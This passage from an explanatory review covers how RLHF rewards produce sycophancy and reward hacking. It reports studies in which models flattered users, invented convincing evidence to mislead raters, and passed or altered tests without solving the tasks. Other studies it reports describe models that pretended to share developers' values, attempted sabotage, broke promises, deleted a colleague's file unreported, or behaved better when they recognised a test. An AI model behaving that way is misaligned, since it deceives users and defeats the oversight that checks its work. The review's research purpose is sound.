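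The researchers next examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with replies that corrected the user. The reward model preferred the agreeing reply to a bare correction 95 per cent of the time, but that comparison was lopsided because the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts at persuasion and the correction gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing reply usually lost, though it still won 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though they were judging somebody else's belief.

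Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Reinforcement learning increased biased feedback and repetition of the user's mistakes. Best-of-n sampling, which started from a different model, reduced repetition of mistakes and also made the model less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user suggested. The reward model rewarded many things besides agreement, so the outcome depended on how else the available answers differed.

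In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) questioned how much human choices are to blame for sycophancy. They pointed out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They used a language model to grade how much responses in three datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The newest dataset, Community Alignment, has raters from five countries.

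| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Equal | Chosen response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest when the user was right. It also varied by dataset. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap between the first and last columns was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

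A weak preference for agreement can still do harm. If we leave out ties, the more agreeable response won about 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60 per cent in the invented example. Much of that preference was appropriate, and a reward model that could always tell true claims from false ones would not extend it to agreement with false ones. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model may learn a broader link between agreement and reward. They did not train models on the data, so their study doesn't show how often this happens.

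### Wrong answers that look right

Human ratings had exposed the over-optimised summaries of 2020. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found cases in which such ratings would have suggested progress where there was none. They chose two tasks with known answers to compare raters' approval with correctness. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program.

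They trained the first model with two reward models, one based on human judgments of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew which answers came from the model after RLHF.

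| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The raters had not become careless either. They used the full three minutes on the arguments both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

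Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's attempt passed 58.3 per cent of them.

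When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled raters far less often. This is good evidence that the reward caused the problem. The size of the effect is less certain in other settings, because the models were small and the raters had little time. But many of the votes developers train on come from people who spend even less time on each rating.

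### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In an exchange that Lambert quotes, it replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

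Within days, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the button data probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreement. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the buttons contributed remains unknown.

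The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward, so the trial was a poor check on that reward. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

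By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over faults in behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

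### A reward for a playful style

OpenAI later traced ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" to a reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5 per cent of answers but 66.7 per cent of mentions of "goblin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, OpenAI found that the reward it had designed to encourage this personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

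OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of goblins became more common there during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion elsewhere. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for later SFT, which reinforced the habit. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so its coding tool needed an explicit instruction to avoid mentioning the creatures. OpenAI does not explain how it built the reward, so the case provides little evidence about human raters. But it shows that rewarding a style in one setting can change a model's behaviour in others, which could also happen with a reward for warmth or support.

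### Changing the reward, the instructions and the raters

Sharma and colleagues found a simple way to improve the reward model. They began each conversation it scored with a user's request for truthful answers and the assistant's promise to provide them. Best-of-n then consistently chose less sycophantic replies. The reward model could evidently distinguish many of the truthful replies but did not normally give them enough weight. A judge that always preferred truthful replies still did much better.

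Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is β × log(A ÷ C), or zero if that is negative. In the invented example it is 0.405 points, which brings agreement back to 20 per cent. They prove that the penalty makes the smallest change to the ordinary RLHF policy, measured by KL divergence, that stops training from increasing agreement. But using it requires detecting both the false belief and the agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

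Giving the judges better instructions may help too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model using language-model judges with different written criteria. One set, meant to promote social harmony, rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Across 20 values such as empathy and supportiveness, the model wrongly agreed with users 39.9 per cent of the time when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9 per cent when they emphasised its opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

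Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are worse judges of answers to their own questions, because they may share the misconception in the question. The preference for answers that agree with false moral claims was largest in Chatbot Arena, where users rate answers to their own prompts, but the three datasets differ in many other ways that could also explain this.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit, but the policy trained on it still misled later raters. Other researchers have tried giving raters critiques, debates or extra tests written by language models. Wen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most of this work had not checked whether such help catches convincing errors.

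### Flattery in 2026

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or were illegal. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which users stated a wrong opinion and models from seven families agreed 63.7 per cent of the time on average (range 46.6 to 95.1 per cent).

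Bhattacharjee and colleagues mostly found lower rates, from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, when they gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to provoke unjustified agreement. The models agreed more often when the user seemed closed to disagreement (34.2 per cent on average) than when the user seemed open to it (14.0 per cent). These studies use different tests, so they can't show a trend, but the lowest rates show that a useful assistant need not be very sycophantic. The newest models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, so the study doesn't cover models released later in 2026.

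### Whether RLHF is to blame, and whether users want it

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and concluded that pretraining and SFT probably contribute to it. Context can also affect sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a paragraph about the user before the message, unjustified agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini and only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus. The reward model may still be partly responsible, however. Sharma and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it, wherever it came from.

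Models that please their raters are sometimes giving people what they want, such as a longer answer, or agreement when the user is right. That does not explain the results of Wen and colleagues, who paid raters more for correct judgments, so that the raters wanted to spot wrong answers but still failed to.

Flattery is less clear-cut. Users seemed to like the GPT-4o update in OpenAI's trial, and Cheng and colleagues report in the 2025 preprint of their study that sycophantic answers increased people's trust in the model, which gives developers a reason to keep them. But in their experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic model also made people less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Flattery can therefore also harm the other person in the conflict, who doesn't rate the answer. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term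 satisfaction. That could correct for flattery that users come to regret, but it still wouldn't account for harm to the other person.

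## 2024–2026: replacing the reward model with tests and model judges

A reward model can overrate unfamiliar responses, and it can learn its raters' preference for flattery. In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid both problems by using a program to check whether an answer is right. Several well-known reasoning models of 2025 learned mainly from rewards based on such checks. Reward hacking persisted, because a test checks only part of what a user wants. Where no program could check the work, developers used language models as judges, which can be fooled much as reward models can.

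### Rewards computed by a program

The simplest verifiable reward compares a model's final answer with a known one. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 if the two are equivalent and −1 if not. For a programming problem, a checker runs the model's program on a set of test cases. Either way, the reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer.

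Many of these recipes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simplified version of PPO. In place of PPO's value function, GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The table works this out for groups of 16, the number that *DAPO* uses.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
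|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

When every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question, so *DAPO* discards such questions and samples others. Training reinforces a successful answer most when it is the only one in the group, which helps the model learn to solve problems it seldom solved before. But if one program in 16 passes the tests by a trick and the other 15 fail, training raises the probability of the trick as strongly as it would that of a real solution.

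Making even a simple check reliable takes work. Mathematical answers come as fractions, roots and formulas, which a program can easily misread, so *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite the questions to have whole-number answers. If the original answer was (a + √b) ÷ c, the new answer became a + b + c. *DAPO* also found that its reward penalised sound reasoning when a response was cut off at the length limit. Leaving those responses out of the loss raised the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30 to 36 per cent.

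### Why DeepSeek avoided reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the best-known model of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained R1-Zero from a base model with reinforcement learning and no SFT. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. Over training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its responses grew much longer.

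DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. It had observed that they are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. Retraining had worked as a remedy for Christiano and colleagues, but DeepSeek in effect chose not to rely on it at this scale.

But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and general questions. To make R1 more usable, DeepSeek added example answers to the training and brought back reward models for tasks that no program could check. It trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses and another for safety on 106,000 labelled responses. It chose the helpfulness pairs so that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, to keep the reward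 model from favouring longer responses.

The policy hacked the helpfulness model anyway. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. DeepSeek therefore used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement-learning stage. Gao and colleagues' curves support this kind of early stopping. The run also supports DeepSeek's stated reason for avoiding reward models in reasoning, although the company published only one curve and no comparison of the two kinds of reward on the same task.

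### Weakening and dropping the KL penalty

DeepSeek kept a KL penalty for R1-Zero but gave it a weight of only 0.001, compared with 0.02 for InstructGPT. It also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which further weakened the penalty's effect. *DAPO* dropped the penalty, as did *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long outputs. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and an OLMo model as other examples of training without it.

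*DAPO* argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, but a model learning to reason at length can move a long way from where it started, so the restriction "is not necessary". A rough calculation shows how large the penalty for moving could become. Suppose a good solution is 10,000 tokens long and training makes each token 5 per cent more probable. The log probability of the whole solution then rises by 10,000 × log 1.05, or 488 nats. InstructGPT's penalised reward would subtract 9.8 points for this, while turning a wrong answer into a right one adds only 2 points on *DAPO*'s scale. With DeepSeek's smaller weight on the penalty, the deduction would be 0.49 points.

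The penalty is also less useful when a program replaces the reward model. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model learned from. A program that compares two whole numbers was not trained on any text, so it is just as accurate after strange reasoning as after ordinary reasoning.

*DAPO* does not separately test the effect of removing the KL penalty. It reports that AIME accuracy rose from 30 to 50 per cent as the researchers added five techniques one after another, but removing the penalty was not one of them. Mathematics experiments by Ackermann and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since the penalty brought no benefit when a program did the scoring. But they warn that dropping it is risky when a reward model or a language model does the scoring.

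A program can also reward the wrong part of a task. R1-Zero's reward, like many others, gave credit for format as well as correctness. A model that solves 3 per cent of problems can at first gain far more reward by perfecting the format than by improving its mathematics. Ackermann and colleagues found that models focused too much on format and that gradient regularisation prevented this.

Training may also make responses less varied. *DAPO* reports that in early runs the responses to some questions became nearly identical, so the policy stopped exploring. It attributes this partly to PPO's 20 per cent limit, under which a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise almost to certainty in a batch, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Raising the upper limit to 28 per cent kept the responses more varied. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set the limit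 to 10 (1,000 per cent), so a token could become 11 times as probable before clipping took effect.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes a different penalty as the remedy. Suppose the reference model uses each of two correct methods half the time, and the policy shifts toward using only one. The usual KL divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, even if the other method disappears entirely. The reverse divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, is 2.8 nats when the second method's probability has fallen to 0.001, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A penalty of this kind therefore guards against forgetting, as the pretraining term did in InstructGPT, and it keeps the policy tied to the starting model even when the usual KL penalty is dropped.

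### Passing the tests without doing the task

A user wants a program to work on every input, but tests cover only some inputs. A program can pass by handling only those inputs, and an agent (a model that acts by running commands and editing files) may be able to change the tests. Wen and colleagues had already seen programs that passed the tests their raters wrote but failed most other tests.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured reward hacking in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Some were told in their instructions that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of these agents cheated.

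That figure depends on the wording. An instruction that passing the visible tests is enough might reasonably suggest that nobody wants more, so it says little about how often the same models cheat in ordinary work. The comparisons between groups are stronger evidence, because Vaid changed one condition at a time. They show how quickly cheating can spread from agent to agent:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
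|---|---|
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat | 34% |
| On a new problem, after earlier seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| On a new problem, after earlier seeing an empty record | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, next to an agent that cheated | 44% |
| In the same networks, all other agents | 2% |

In the experiments that changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Rejecting a cheat therefore does not undo the effect of showing it to other agents. No weights changed in these experiments, so the agents were responding to what they had read. Even one cheat in the record is evidence that the team works by cheating, and the agents responded to it much as a base model responds to a few-shot prompt.

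Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) summarises a test in which the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, so they legitimately solved only 26.1 per cent. When the researchers added a plain request to work legitimately, and then a stricter version with a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning of automatic failure, the overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Even under the strictest prompt, eight models still passed some challenges by cheating. In four models, an instruction against cheating increased it. The remaining cheating also shifted from the most obvious method towards a less obvious one.

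Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites one that found it in 0.3 per cent of logs and another in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. Those audits covered other models and used different counting methods, but a tenfold gap also suggests that the result depends heavily on how closely auditors look. Efroni (2026) tries to reduce this uncertainty in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* by building known shortcuts into tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This also lets researchers check whether a warning prevents shortcuts it does not mention.

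### Language models as judges

For many tasks, a program can't grade a response by comparing it with a correct answer. There are many ways to write a correct proof, and an explanation can be right but unclear. Developers therefore often ask a language model to grade the work against written criteria, sometimes with a correct answer for reference. Such a judge needs no training on human choices, and developers can change what it rewards by rewriting its instructions. But it is still a neural network, and reinforcement learning will train the model to produce answers that the judge overrates.

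Ackermann and colleagues trained their larger policy without restraint, and it ended up far worse at school mathematics than it began because it learned to get high marks from its judge with wrong answers. This happened even though the judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, had access to the correct answer and only had to compare two answers rather than solve the problem. In the run they plot for a smaller policy, the true reward first rose and then collapsed.

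An invented example shows how a judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and useless as a reward. Suppose it accepts 95 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, but also accepts 60 per cent of replies that merely look like a finished solution and contain no mathematics. If a policy solves a share s of the problems honestly, it is accepted this often:

0.95 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s).

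If a policy solves 40 per cent of the problems, the judge accepts 41 per cent of its real attempts, which is less often than it accepts an empty reply. Attempting a problem earns more reward only if the policy can solve it more than 61 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning would therefore teach the policy to submit empty replies to the problems where it most needed to improve. A developer who tested the judge on ordinary solutions would find it 95 per cent accurate and miss the fault.

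A larger judge should be harder to fool, as larger reward models were, and the judge in this experiment was far smaller than those leading developers can afford. But more precise criteria would not have helped, because the judge misapplied a criterion that was already as simple as matching an answer.

### Whether learning to cheat changes other behaviour

A model that learns to exploit tests can do more harm than writing unreliable code. Anthropic examined whether reward hacking can lead to tampering with the reward itself in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). It published a larger study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, in November 2025.

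Researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways no test had rewarded, such as cooperating with people who had malicious aims, pretending to share its developers' values, and attempting sabotage while working as a coding agent. Ordinary safety training on chat-style requests restored good behaviour in chats, but some of the misbehaviour remained when the model worked as an agent.

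One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that the shortcut was allowed. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, even though training rewarded the same actions with or without the prompt.

The document account of base models offers a rough explanation. Suppose a model treats its behaviour as coming from one of two characters, an obedient one with probability 0.99 and a defiant one with probability 0.01. The defiant character cheats 90 per cent of the time, with or without permission. The obedient one cheats 90 per cent of the time with permission and 1 per cent of the time without it. If training reinforces a cheat that the prompt did not permit, the probability of the defiant character rises to 0.48, because that character was 90 times as likely to cheat. If the prompt permitted the cheat, both characters were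 equally likely to do it, and the probability stays at 0.01. These figures are invented, and gradient updates do not literally follow Bayes' rule, but the example fits the result that permission mattered more than the act.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) similarly explains the remedy as narrowing the gap between what developers intend and what training rewards. It treats the remedy as only a partial solution, citing *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026), which warns that common remedies can hide the problem until something in the context triggers it. Inoculation also does not stop the cheating itself, so developers still need to fix their tests. In October 2026, MediaPost's *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* described further work by Anthropic on models that take shortcuts in training.

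### Models that respond to what the grader wants

A model could get high rewards by learning many separate tricks, or by learning one general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the general habit reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one. This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, and further training cannot remove it because both models already get the full reward.

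To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and somebody else, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
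3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much more often each behaviour occurred when the grader was supposed to prefer it.

A model that followed the leadership would change its behavior to match the leadership's supposed preference, while a reward-seeking model would match the grader's. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no example to imitate. Most of the tests used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, though it did less well with the model trained to please users.

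They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities only, without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. The results changed little during the run when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against European law. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, because better absorption should have widened every gap.

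In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards completing the task | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded completion doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to the 87 per cent. It was already behaving as though finishing the task was what counted, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It mostly stopped breaking its promise once it believed that the grader valued honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

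In one example the researchers selected, a user asked for an odd number, but other text showed that a grader would reward an even one. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would ignore the user.

Models shifted further towards the grader's preferred style after training on tests they could cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by altering the tests. The one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training had changed more than a few narrow habits. This fits Anthropic's finding that learning to cheat on tests also changes a model's behaviour elsewhere, though here the effect was on style rather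 than serious misbehaviour.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single run, and the researchers acknowledge that their tasks were short and simple. They also had to adjust the documents repeatedly before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that it does not seek reward or that it did not learn what the documents said. The o3 checkpoints were not the version customers used, so the study shows that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but does not show how much remains after a released model's safety training.

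### Cheating rates in December 2026

By mid-2026 several organisations were measuring how often released models cheat. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that all five frontier models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

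In early December, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents built on 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds the cheating rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

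| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of this table are far too large to be chance, but small differences near the top mean much less. Each scenario contributes up to 4 percentage points to the average, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 per cent. Another choice of scenarios could easily reverse the order of Astra and Sol.

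Besides tricking a scoring program, Gray Swan's definition also includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. That agent may have been careless rather than trying to raise its score, so a low rate on this test reflects good judgment as well as a weak tendency to cheat.

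The rates show that frequent cheating is not an inevitable result of building a capable agent. Whether they show better aims is harder to say. A model might cheat less because it is trying to do what the user wants, or because it has learned to recognise the situations in which developers check. Suppose it recognises a test in a share q of runs. Then

measured rate = q × rate when it recognises a test + (1 − q) × rate when it does not.

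A measured cheating rate of 0.8 per cent could come from a model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of all runs, or from one that recognises nine tests in ten, never cheats in those, and cheats in 8 per cent of the rest. In real use, with no test to recognise, the second model would cheat 8 per cent of the time, ten times the measured rate.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that models cannot memorise them from training data, but a model can still recognise that a situation looks like a test of honesty. This happened when Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's wishes in the prompt. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer. Partly to avoid this problem, the researchers changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning.

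Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. Less than five months later, GPT-6.2 Sol had one of the lowest rates in Gray Swan's table. The two tests differ too much to measure the improvement, but the behaviour probably did change. Training against cheating could have caused this by changing what the model tries to do, or by teaching it which shortcuts get caught. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training against covert misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

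The distinction matters little for many users, because a model that behaves well only when it might be checked will still behave well on work that resembles the tests. It matters more for long tasks that nobody can check, and for teams of agents, since Vaid's agents rarely cheated when working alone but usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it.

Reports from ordinary use suggest that the problem occurs outside tests but can't show how often. The project Reward Hacking in the Wild collects public complaints about AI agents and lists 3,607 of them in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. An automatic classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the incidents, and nobody knows how many tasks went well. Højmark and colleagues' method comes closer to measuring a model's aims, because it examines how behaviour would change if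 the grader rewarded something else. However, they published it four months before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.
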